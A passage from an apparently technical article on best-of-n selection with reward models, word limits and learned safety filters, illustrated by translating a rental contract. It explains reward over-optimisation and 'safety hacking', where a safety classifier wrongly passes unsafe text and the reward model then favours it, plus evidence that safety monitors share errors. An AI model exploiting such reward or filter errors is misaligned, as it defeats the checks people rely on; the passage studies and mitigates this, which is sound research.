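A filter leaves the reward model fewer candidates to choose from. If 30% of candidates pass a rule, about five of the 16 remain. The best of those scores on average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean of the passing candidates, compared with 1.8 for the best of all 16. If the noise is normal, as described earlier, and passing candidates are neither better nor worse than others, the winner scores 1.5 points above average but is actually about 0.8 points better. The filter reduces the real gain and the overstatement by the same proportion.

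However, the KL divergence stays almost the same. Filtering and then picking the highest score is equivalent to best-of-16 under a ranking that puts every passing candidate above every failing one, so the total is still about 1.8 nats. The rule accounts for log(1/0.3) = 1.2 nats of this, and the reward model for only about 0.6. If the system resamples until 16 candidates pass, the reward model's share returns to 1.8 nats and the total rises to 3.0.

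A small pool can still be risky if the rule favours unusual texts. Suppose only 2% of the translations of a long legal definition fit within 25 words. Some may be concise, but others will fit because they leave out an exception or drop the articles. The language model rarely produces texts this short, so the reward model has probably had little training on them. If every passing candidate leaves something out, selection favours the omission that lowers the score least. Yu and colleagues' explanation of over-optimisation would then apply even to a small pool.

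A constraint can also limit how far selection exploits a reward model's error. If the model overrates long sentences, a 25-word limit excludes sentences over 25 words. Whether a constraint makes selection safer therefore depends on the reward model's particular faults. A developer can check by having people rate the texts selected with and without the constraint.

A word limit on the whole document adds a further problem, because making one sentence longer leaves fewer words for the others. Selection will tend to give the extra words to sentences where the reward model overestimates the benefit of a longer version, which is another instance of the winner's curse.

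Heavy-tailed scores can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which gives them heavy tails but leaves every ranking unchanged. When they trained a language model on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, its reward from a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed. Such a change doesn't affect best-of-16 in a single pool, but it can change a joint selection under a word limit. Here are the damage clause and the moving date again, with new invented scores and room for only one of the longer versions:

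| Sentence | Short version | Long version | Gain | Gain after raising scores to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage clause | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 255 |
| Moving date | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 379 |

The damage clause gets the extra words under the original scores, but the moving date gets them under the transformed scores, even though the ranking within each sentence is the same.

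## When the constraint is itself a learned model

A learned filter makes errors that selection can exploit, whereas a program that counts words does not. Suppose the company also requires that no translated sentence change what the tenant owes. Checking this takes a model, which will occasionally accept a sentence that is missing a "not". If the reward model then scores that sentence highest in its pool, the mistake ends up in the contract.

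Wachi and colleagues call it *safety hacking* when the returned text passes the learned filter but breaks the real rule. They split it into two stages. In *contamination*, the filter wrongly accepts unsafe text. In *amplification*, the reward model ranks that text above safe text, which further increases unsafe output. "Unsafe" can stand for any violation a learned model is supposed to catch, including a dropped "not".

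Contamination can come from ordinary errors in the cost model. Pandit and colleagues found that the scores from Safe RLHF's cost model depended more on keywords than on meaning. It rated a reply as unsafe for mentioning lockpicks, even though the reply only advised calling a locksmith, and they warn that it can pass harmful text that avoids such words. Their own cost model matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time. LARA, a method by Chittepu and colleagues that penalizes a learned cost instead of filtering by it, depends on the cost model in the same way.

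### How a rare error becomes likely

In the simplest case, a language model can write only two texts. It writes an unsafe one with probability ε and a safe one otherwise. The filter accepts both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. Best-of-n then returns the unsafe text whenever the pool contains it, which happens with probability:

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001, this probability is 0.1% for one candidate, 1.6% for 16, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. Yet both models are very accurate on average. The filter is right about 99.9% of the samples, and the reward model's average error can be as small as we like, because any advantage in score is enough for a text to be selected. If the filter accepted a tenth as much unsafe text, the same probabilities would occur with about ten times as many candidates.

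In real pools, some safe texts also score highly. Pick any score t. Let S be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let U be the same probability for an unsafe sample. If no safe candidate exceeds t and at least one unsafe candidate does, the system returns unsafe text. Wachi and colleagues therefore get a lower bound:

P(unsafe text returned) ≥ (1 − S)ⁿ − (1 − S − U)ⁿ

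The bound holds for every t, so we can use whichever t makes it highest. Swapping the roles of safe and unsafe candidates gives an upper bound, since the system must return safe text if a safe candidate scores above t and no unsafe one does.

As n grows, the selected text becomes certain to be unsafe if the highest scores among accepted texts come almost entirely from unsafe ones. More precisely, this happens if we can keep raising the score threshold t so that the expected number of safe candidates above it, nS, shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, nU, grows without limit. For example, this condition holds if true rewards are bounded and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a wider spread for unsafe texts. A filter that accepts less unsafe text delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it, unless it accepts none.

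The paper's simulation has this property. Each candidate has a 39% chance of being safe and accepted, a 1% chance of being unsafe and accepted, and a 60% chance of being rejected. Accepted texts have a true reward of 0.8 if they are safe and 0.2 if they are unsafe. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe texts and 1.0 on unsafe ones. The unsafe share of returned texts rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192, and average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200.

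The same settings imply a rate of about 3% for n = 16 and 29% for n = 256, so a developer who tested only small pools would hardly notice the problem. With t = 1.7 and n = 8,192, the lower bound guarantees an unsafe share of at least 98%.

Wachi and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. When the reward model's errors varied as little for unsafe texts as for safe ones, the unsafe share fell to zero by n = 32, even though the filter was no better. When the errors for unsafe texts had a standard deviation of 0.6, the unsafe share reached 70% at n = 8,192.

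### The experiment with language models

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the ones that passed. Wachi and colleagues then repeated the selection with a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, using the same responses and filter decisions.

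A system can return unsafe text in two ways. Either every accepted candidate is unsafe, in which case the ranking makes no difference, or the pool contains both kinds and an unsafe candidate wins. The table gives the share of returned responses in each category:

| | One candidate | 256 candidates, Beaver | 256 candidates, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe candidates passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
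| An unsafe candidate beat a safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Larger pools helped in the first category because they usually contained a safe alternative. The whole difference between the reward models came from the second category, where, with Beaver but not with Skywork, competition from unsafe candidates outweighed the benefit of a larger pool.

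Beaver's training may explain this. According to Pandit and colleagues, the Safe RLHF project, which Beaver comes from, trains its reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. When a request is harmful, the most helpful answer is often unsafe. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it suggests that a reward model should account for safety even when a filter is supposed to handle it.

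The pattern also appeared with another filter, ShieldGemma, although the increase was smaller. With Beaver, the unsafe share rose from 12.1% for one candidate to 14.8% for 256. The share from pools with only unsafe candidates fell to 1.0%, and the share from competition rose to 13.8%. The system returned nothing for 14% of prompts with one candidate but only 1% with 256, so the number of unsafe responses rose faster than the unsafe share.

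A classifier from HarmBench, one of the three prompt collections, labeled responses as safe or unsafe, and no people checked its labels. The classifier makes mistakes too, and if it misses the same texts as Llama Guard, the true rates are higher than reported. Every prompt asked for something harmful, though, so the rates should be much lower in ordinary use. The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is also far from the near-certainty in the simulation. It shows that amplification can occur in pools of up to 256, but is little evidence of how it would continue in larger ones.

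### Constrained pessimistic sampling

Wachi and colleagues propose a less aggressive way to choose among the accepted candidates, adapted from a method for selection without a filter. *Constrained pessimistic sampling* works as follows:

1. Filter the pool, and return nothing if no candidate passes.
2. Clip the rewards to a fixed range, so that an extreme score counts no more than the top of the range.
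3. Give each candidate a weight of (clipped reward − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Choose λ so that the weights average 1.
4. Draw one candidate at random in proportion to the weights.

A larger β makes the weights more equal, and a very small β brings the method close to picking the top-scoring text. No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the clipping range, which limits how much selection can raise the probability of any accepted text, however large the pool is.

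In the simulation, R was 4 and β was 1, so no text could become more than five times as likely. Because unsafe texts made up 2.5% of the accepted ones, the unsafe share could not exceed 12.5% for any n. It stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. When β was 0.02, it reached 15.2% for n = 8,192.

The method limits amplification but does not reduce contamination. If 9% of accepted texts are unsafe, it cannot identify them, and if only unsafe texts pass, it returns one of them. It can also do worse than picking the top-scoring candidate. With Skywork and 256 candidates, 8.7% of its selections were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for the top-scoring candidates. Skywork's highest scores tended to go to safe responses, so weaker selection lost some of that protection. The method is best seen as a safeguard against a reward model like Beaver, and it can make selections less safe when the reward model is better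 than expected.

### From sentences to documents

A single unsafe sentence makes a whole document unsafe. If 1% of selected sentences break a rule and the errors are independent, about 18% of 20-sentence contracts will contain a violation (1 − 0.99²⁰). Reducing that to 1% of contracts would require a per-sentence rate of about 0.05%.

Errors in the same contract probably aren't independent. A filter that misclassifies one clause about deposits may misclassify the next, which would cluster the violations in fewer contracts. At a rate of 1% per sentence, the average is 0.2 violations per contract however they cluster, but the share of contracts affected can range from 1%, if violations always come 20 at a time, to 20%, if no contract has more than one.

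Exact rules can make the learned filter's errors matter more. A word limit may exclude the only safe version of a sentence and leave only an unsafe one that the filter wrongly accepted. The program then has to use the unsafe version, whatever its reward.

Some violations, such as two clauses that contradict each other, exist only in the assembled text, so the filter has to read whole contracts. Searching all possible contracts would expose the filter's rare mistakes as readily as a document score's, so checking only a shortlist is safer here too. Wachi and colleagues' theory covers independent samples that the system filters once and then ranks. They suspect that methods that repeatedly steer towards high scores amplify errors more, but they did not test any such methods.

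*Conformal* methods control the error rate of whole responses directly. They use responses already checked for errors to calibrate a filter that removes doubtful claims until only a chosen share of responses still contains a false one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports that this often leaves responses incomplete or unhelpful. A translated contract can't omit a clause, so a system would have to send the doubtful sentences to a translator instead of removing them.

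### Stricter thresholds

A stricter filter is the obvious response to contamination. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that how much it can help depends on how the system chooses among accepted candidates. If the system chooses at random, its success rate can't exceed the share of accepted candidates that are good, however many it samples. If it picks the highest-scoring one, the limit is the share of good candidates among those with the very highest scores. A stricter threshold therefore helps best-of-n only if it removes bad candidates from the top of the reward ranking.

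A stricter threshold also rejects more good candidates. Iyengar analysed an AI agent that fixed software bugs, with a language model judging each fix. With only one attempt per bug, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct fixes and there was no other attempt to use instead. A planning method that Iyengar calibrated on labelled examples used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The contract's pools of 16 can lose some candidates, but a stricter threshold leaves more pools empty.

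Some of a classifier's mistakes remain at almost any threshold because it makes them with high confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often safety classifiers were wrong with over 90% confidence, and found that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest overall, made many more such errors than the paper's own model. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a classifier that reasoned before answering gave 99.8% of its scores at essentially 0 or 1, which left no range for adjusting the threshold.

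A threshold that works on one set of texts may also fail on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set thresholds that produced no false alarms in 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On harmless replies to new kinds of request, the false-alarm rates were 8% and 36%. For the first model, changing the threshold also cut the real problems detected from 11 out of 19 to 1.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that ordinary thresholds don't generally guarantee an error rate among accepted outputs, and describes methods that calibrate for that rate. In reranking, the client receives the top-scoring accepted text, so the developer should calibrate on these top-scoring texts rather than on all accepted ones.

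### A second filter

Suppose 5% of candidates are unsafe and a filter misses a tenth of them. Then about 0.5% of all candidates are unsafe but accepted, and 80% of contracts have at least one such candidate among their 320. If candidates must also pass a second filter that misses a tenth of unsafe candidates, independently of the first, that share of contracts falls to 15%. But if the second filter misses half of the unsafe candidates the first one missed, the share falls only to 55%.

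The evidence suggests that judges' errors overlap considerably. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. If the judges had erred independently at the same average rate, that share would have been at most about 15%. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on difficult science questions, the same procedure reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, so the benefit of voting depends on the task.

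Safety filters also tend to make the same errors. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested filters that check requests rather than responses. In 15 of 21 pairs, both filters missed the same harmful requests more often than independent errors would predict, and combining two filters barely helped when the total false-alarm rate stayed the same. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that many of the high-risk errors by groups of three medical models were unanimous.

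Requiring a candidate to pass both filters can never let in more unsafe text than using one filter alone, whereas a majority vote can. But it leaves more pools with no passing candidate. A second filter is probably most useful when it works differently from the first. To catch translations that drop a "not", a program could flag every case where the German sentence contains *nicht* or *kein* but the English translation has no negative word. It would raise some false alarms, but its mistakes would be largely unrelated to a language model's.

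### Auditing the selected text

Like a reward model, a filter needs testing on the texts that the system selects. If human reviewers find no violation in 300 of the system's contracts, chosen at random, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its contracts contain a violation, provided the reviewers miss nothing. This calculation doesn't require the errors in different sentences to be independent.

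Reviewers can also find out which stage needs fixing. For each pool, they label the winner and one accepted candidate drawn at random, without knowing which is which. If the winners are unsafe more often, the reward model is amplifying the filter's errors, and replacing the reward model or using constrained pessimistic sampling may help. If both are unsafe equally often, the developer should work on the filter.

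An audit costs less if reviewers check only the doubtful cases. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested content moderation models on seven safety benchmarks and found that having people review the least confident decisions lowered the error rate on the rest, though the size of the reduction varied widely between models. Such a review would miss errors made with high confidence, so the audit also needs a random sample.

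The results apply only to the system that the reviewers audited. Iyengar found that a fixed set of software tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the older model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Extrapolating to larger pools is also unreliable. When the system picked the highest-scoring fix for each software bug, Iyengar's detailed model predicted the success rate less accurately than a simple curve. A developer who changes the reference model, the reward model, the threshold or n should therefore audit the selected texts again.

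## Limiting over-optimisation at selection time

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to sample fewer candidates. Other remedies keep the large pool and change how the system picks from it. Each has a setting to tune, so the fair comparison is with best-of-n at a well-chosen n, which uses less compute than they do.

### Choosing n with a held-out judge

A developer can choose n by experiment. The system samples a large pool of candidates for each of a few hundred calibration prompts, and a judge that plays no part in selection rates them. The developer then uses the subset formula from *WebGPT* to estimate the winners' average rating at each n, and picks the n with the highest average. The judge can be a person, or a model that needs too much compute to run on every text.

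Khalaf and colleagues automate the last step with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It replaces each proxy score with its rank u, between 0 and 1, and writes q(u) for the judged quality at that rank. It then solves for the n at which a small increase no longer changes average quality:

∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor in brackets is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n). At n = 16, a slightly larger pool therefore makes the top 6% of texts more likely to be selected and all others less likely. At the best n, a slight increase in pool size gains as much quality from the top texts as it loses from the rest.

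In an invented example, a text's true quality equals its proxy rank, scaled from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% of texts are worthless. The highest-ranked of n candidates then has an average quality of n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. This rises from 0.49 for one candidate to 0.81 for 9 or 10, then falls to 0.79 for 16 and 0.36 for 100. If only the top 0.1% were worthless, the best n would be 31.

HedgeTune relies on quality having a single peak as n varies, which isn't guaranteed, so it is safer to plot quality across the whole range of n. The curve is usually flat near the peak, which makes the best n hard to identify. With 400 prompts, the margin of error on the difference in average quality between two values of n is about a tenth of that difference's standard deviation across prompts. Values that are hard to tell apart are about equally good, so picking the wrong one does little harm. But the highest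 of many noisy averages tends to be too high, for the same reason that the winning text's reward score is, so the developer should measure the final quality on new prompts.

The same n also has to work for every prompt. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, by Huang, Block and colleagues, warns that it may be impossible to know where over-optimisation starts for a particular prompt. If the judge used to choose n shares the reward model's errors, the chosen n will be too large.

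### Penalties for unusual texts

If selection goes wrong because it picks texts unlike those the reward model learned from, the system can lower the scores of unusual texts. Jinnai and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024, called *regularised best-of-n*. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the penalty is a Wasserstein distance between embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and similar texts have similar lists. The Wasserstein distance measures how far we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another.

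For a system that returns one particular text, this distance is easy to work out. We have to move everything the reference model might write onto that text, so the distance is the average distance from the text to a random sample. The rest of the pool provides an estimate:

net score = r(y) − β × (average distance from y to the other candidates)

Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the candidate closest on average to the others. Best-of-n can be combined with it by subtracting β times a candidate's average distance from its reward score. Setting β to zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β gives minimum Bayes risk decoding. For example, if one candidate scores 0.90 at an average distance of 0.45 and a more typical one scores 0.86 at a distance of 0.20, the typical one wins once β exceeds 0.16.

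Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this method improved on best-of-n as n grew, but object that the number of comparisons grows with the square of n. A pool of 512 has 130,816 pairs, but a pool of 16 has only 120, so the objection hardly applies to the rental contract. A more serious problem is that a translation with a missing "not" is very similar to the correct ones and would probably get almost no penalty. If most of the pool misreads a clause in the same way, the penalty even favours the misreading.

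Yu and colleagues' own method, *caution*, measures how unusual a text looks to the reward model:

1. Take the first several layers of the reward model and freeze them. For any text, they output a list of numbers, its internal features.
2. Sample ordinary responses from the reference model, and train a small second network to predict those features. This needs prompts but no human ratings.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared error of the prediction. The network has practised only on ordinary texts, so a large error suggests an unusual one.
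4. Subtract λ times the error from the reward, after putting both on a common scale, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The extra computation per candidate is about the same as the reward model's. The table gives accuracy on the three tests with the OASST reward model. The second column shows best-of-n at its best n, and the other columns use all 512 candidates. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K problems.

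| Test | Reward only, best n | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With 512 candidates, combining caution with the reward did far better than using the reward alone. Compared with the reward alone at a well-chosen n, the combination scored about 2 points higher on GSM8K but lower on the other two tests. Choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward (last column) did best on those two harder tests, and nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K. Much of the benefit therefore came from overruling a poor reward model, and a good one would leave less to gain.

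Two of the paper's examples suggest how the penalty works. Out of 1,000 responses to a problem about laundry, the reward model gave the top rank to a long one that had the wrong answer and ignored the required format. Caution moved it to 996th place. For another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted response rose from 976th to first. A response that ignores the required format is easy to detect as unusual, but contract translations rarely differ so obviously.

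Final accuracy depends on what the second network predicts and how large it is. When it predicted the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy with 512 candidates never exceeded 75%. Larger networks predicted the features about twice as accurately but gave slightly lower final accuracy, because they also predicted the features of unusual texts well. Accuracy was less sensitive to λ, staying between 80% and 81% on GSM8K with weights of 60% to 80% on the penalty. Yu and colleagues expect the best weight to be higher for less reliable reward models, so a developer still needs some judged texts to set it.

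### Choosing at random among good candidates

*Soft best-of-n* draws one candidate from the pool at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n. Two other rules also choose partly at random. Huang and colleagues' *pessimistic sampling*, which Wachi and colleagues adapted for use with a safety filter, weights candidates by how far they score above a cut-off, and a larger β makes the weights more equal. Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the pool, such as the best 4 of 64 candidates for M = 16.

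Suppose a pool has four candidates that score 0, 1, 2 and 5 standard deviations above the average. The score of 5 is so extreme that it is probably an error. These are the chances of returning each candidate:

| Rule | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Soft, λ = 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| Soft, λ = 0.25 | 13% | 17% | 22% | 47% |
| Soft on ranks, λ = 10 | 0.3% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
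| Pessimistic, β = 4 | 13% | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| Random from the top half | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

With raw scores, the soft rule gives little protection against an extreme error unless λ is so low that the rule also often returns poor candidates. HedgeTune avoids this by replacing each score with the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score lower. If scores are normally distributed, the candidates at 2 and 5 standard deviations above the mean are then only 0.02 apart.

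All these rules limit how much selection can favour any text, however large the pool becomes. With soft selection on ranks at λ = 10, no text can become more than about 10 times as likely. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* quotes a theorem showing that, as n grows, the output of soft best-of-n approaches the reference distribution reweighted by e^(λr). The KL divergence between the two is at most log(1 + C/n), where C doesn't depend on n. Once the two are close, extra candidates make the sampling more exact but don't strengthen the selection.

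HedgeTune can also choose λ. Raising λ moves probability towards the higher-ranked candidates in each pool, which helps only if those candidates tend to be better. The best λ is therefore the one at which the covariance between rank and judged quality, weighted by the selection probabilities and averaged over the pools, is zero. If the proxy is wrong everywhere, the best λ is 0, which means picking a candidate at random.

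Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using a proxy whose highest scores they had deliberately reversed. With the top 5% reversed, soft selection at the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n when there were about 50 or more candidates. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In cases where the reward from best-of-n peaked and then fell, soft selection with a tuned λ kept the peak reward.

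But best-of-n with a smaller n also reached its peak, and needed fewer samples. When selection is based on ranks, soft selection from a huge pool at λ = 10 returns a text at the 90th percentile on average, with a KL divergence of 1.30 nats from the original output distribution. Ordinary best-of-9 also averages the 90th percentile, with a divergence of 1.31 nats. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that Khalaf and colleagues' methods improve little on best-of-n, because best-of-n already limits KL divergence.

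Khalaf and colleagues' third method, *Best-of-Poisson*, draws the number of candidates at random. Its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for its average proxy rank. That makes it a convenient way to set an average of, say, 3.5 candidates, but it over-optimises like best-of-n if the average is too high.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses the gap in true reward between soft best-of-n and the best possible policy. It reports, from both theory and experiments, that smoothing reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor. This fits the other evidence, since there is little reason to pass over the top-scoring text when the proxy is good.

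The calculated figures below compare the rules using the invented reward model whose top 1% of texts are worthless. Each rule is applied to ranks at roughly its best setting. All figures but the first assume a very large pool.

| Rule | Setting | Average quality | Worthless texts returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 9 | 0.81 | 9% |
| Soft | λ = 10 | 0.81 | 10% |
| Pessimistic | β = 0.03 | 0.84 | 8% |
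| Random from the top 1/M | M = 7 | 0.86 | 7% |

Picking from the top seventh does best here because it never returns a text below the 86th percentile. But its advantage over nine ordinary candidates is small, and a different kind of fault could change the order of the methods.

Random choice has a drawback in long documents, because the small risk of picking a low-ranked text adds up. Soft selection at λ = 10 returns a text from the bottom half of the ranking 0.7% of the time. If the system chose all 20 sentences of the contract this way, 13% of contracts would contain at least one such sentence, compared with 4% for best-of-9.

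### Is plain best-of-n good enough?

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can be worse than necessary even at the best n, while Sriraman and Block prove that at the right n it is about as good as any method can be. The two proofs are compatible because the papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, measure errors and results differently.

Huang and colleagues measure the reward model by its squared error, averaged over what the reference model ordinarily writes. Call the square root of this error ε. They measure the result by average true reward, compared with some better system that favours good texts. Let C be how many times likelier that system makes its own texts than the reference model does, on average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the better system by at most a constant times:

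C · log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good text, while the second term grows because selection can make any text up to n times as likely. The average squared error on selected texts can therefore be n times as large as on texts sampled without selection, and the root-mean-square error √n times as large.

The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of roughly ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n can do no better. They also show that pessimistic sampling achieves a shortfall proportional to ε, which no method can improve on in general. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.01 with best-of-n and 0.001 with pessimistic sampling. The guarantee for pessimistic sampling also holds for every sufficiently large n, because β rather than n sets the strength of selection. However,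 the ideal β depends on ε and C, which nobody knows in practice.

Sriraman and Block argue that squared error makes little sense for reward models trained on comparisons, because it depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect best-of-n. They instead use the *pairwise error*, the share of random pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order, with ties counted as half. They measure the result by *win rate*, the probability that the returned text is better than a random one from the reference model. Under these definitions, the damage from over-optimisation is at most about n times the pairwise error, up to a logarithmic factor. At the best n, the total shortfall is as small as any method can achieve, up to the same factor.

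Most of the difference comes from measuring win rate instead of average reward. In Huang and colleagues' difficult cases, the reward model's estimates are far from the true reward for a small set of rare texts. Average reward reflects the size of each mistake, while win rate counts a text that is slightly worse than average and a disastrous one as the same lost comparison. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in average reward.

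Win rate is a sensible measure for chatbot answers, where evaluators usually ask which of two responses people prefer. It is less suitable for the rental contract, because a clause that reverses who pays for repairs does far more harm than a clumsy one. The theory less favourable to best-of-n is therefore more relevant here.

A developer cannot use either theory to choose n. Ignoring constants, Sriraman and Block's bound is informative at n = 16 only if the reward model misorders fewer than about 1.5% of pairs. The best model in Zhou and Li's test misordered 30%, although those pairs were chosen to be difficult.

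Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n over-optimises when n is too large. Their rule of picking from the top 1/M prevents this because no text can become more than M times as likely. They prove that the rule matches tuned best-of-n, apart from an extra loss of at most about 1/n, and that pessimistic sampling can do many times worse on win rate. The paper contains no experiments. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when developers don't need a guarantee for large n.

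Huang and colleagues ran experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with 20,000 responses per prompt. They compared pessimistic sampling at its best β with best-of-n at a fixed n of 8,192. Across 44 combinations of language model, reward model and test, pessimistic sampling had the higher average in 28 and best-of-n in 15, with one tie. Many of the differences were within the margin of error.

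The quality of the reward model mattered most. With OASST, the smallest of the four, pessimistic sampling won ten of eleven comparisons and tied the other. With ArmoRM, the largest, best-of-n won seven of eleven. When OASST was used to select among Mistral-7B's answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy relative to a single sample rose by 4% under pessimistic sampling and fell by 12% under best-of-n. With ArmoRM, it rose by 53% under pessimistic sampling and 64% under best-of-n.

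This comparison favours pessimistic sampling because its setting was tuned, while n was not tuned for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues say that the two methods perform similarly when n is tuned as well. They suggest this is because, in their theory, best-of-n with the right n is already close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong. The experiments therefore don't test the kind of text for which the theory predicts an advantage for pessimistic sampling. On present evidence, a developer with judged data should tune n first. Pessimistic sampling is a safeguard for developers who must use a weak reward model on a large pool and can't check where quality starts to fall.

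### Several reward models

Another approach is to score each candidate with several reward models and treat disagreement as a warning. The system can return the candidate with the highest average score, the one with the highest minimum, or the one with the highest average minus λ times the variance. Here are three candidates for one sentence, with invented scores:

| Candidate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum | Variance |
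|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.062 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.0001 |

The average selects A over B. The minimum selects B, as does the variance penalty if λ is above about 0.5. All three rules select C over both, which is the right result if C is an excellent translation. But if C is a smooth sentence that omits an exception, and all three models overrate smooth sentences, no rule based on disagreement between the models can reject it.

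In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that reward model ensembles help reduce over-optimisation. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Shared errors put a ceiling on the benefit of the average. If each of K models has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is:

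σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging the scores of more reward models reduces only the error that the models don't share. In the earlier example, quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. When one model picks the best of 16 texts, the true quality of its pick is on average 1.25 points above the mean. With five models whose errors are independent, this rises to 1.61 points. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models give 1.40 points and infinitely many give only 1.44. A perfect reward model would give 1.77.

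Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, because they all learn from the same annotator biases, such as a preference for long answers. Starting from the same pretrained model probably adds more shared errors. Three reward models from different developers may therefore be more useful than ten copies of one model trained with different random seeds.

Yu and colleagues object to the cost of ensembles, since a good reward model is expensive to train and most organisations train only one for each purpose. Later work tried to reduce the computation ensembles need. In 2024, for example, Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models into one, so each text needs only one evaluation. But the averaged model doesn't show where the original models disagreed, so it can't supply a variance penalty.

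### Which remedies work for joint selection

A penalty on each candidate fits joint selection without any change to the algorithms. The program computes the penalty aᵢ(k) for candidate k of sentence i before it selects anything, and replaces the reward rᵢ(k) with:

rᵢ(k) − λ aᵢ(k)

The adjusted reward is still one fixed number per candidate, so the integer program stays linear, and dynamic programming and the Viterbi algorithm remain exact. The adjustment can use caution, the average distance to the other candidates in the pool, or the variance or minimum of several reward models' scores on one sentence.

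Adding up each sentence's minimum score across the reward models can be too pessimistic for a whole document. Suppose one model scores two sentences 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. The minimums add up to 0, although both models give the document a total of 1. To maximise the lowest total instead, the program adds a variable z and maximises it, requiring z to be no higher than the document's total under each reward model. These constraints are linear, so an ordinary solver can handle them.

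The variance of a document's total score is harder to penalise because it depends on whether the reward models disagree in the same direction on different sentences. Calculating it takes a term for every pair of candidates from different sentences, 48,640 in all. A penalty on the assembled text, such as caution applied to the whole contract, can't be split into a fixed number for each candidate. The system can apply either penalty to a shortlist.

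Random selection needs more care, because drawing sentences separately ignores the rules that connect them. If ten sentences mention the *Mieter* and each draw is equally likely to use "tenant" or "lessee", all ten use the same word only 0.2% of the time. The system has to draw a whole permitted document, with probability proportional to e raised to λ times its total reward.

Under a word limit, dynamic programming can do this exactly. The program replaces the maximum in the earlier formula with a sum:

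Zᵢ(w) = Σₖ e^(λ rᵢ(k)) · Zᵢ₋₁(w − wᵢ(k))

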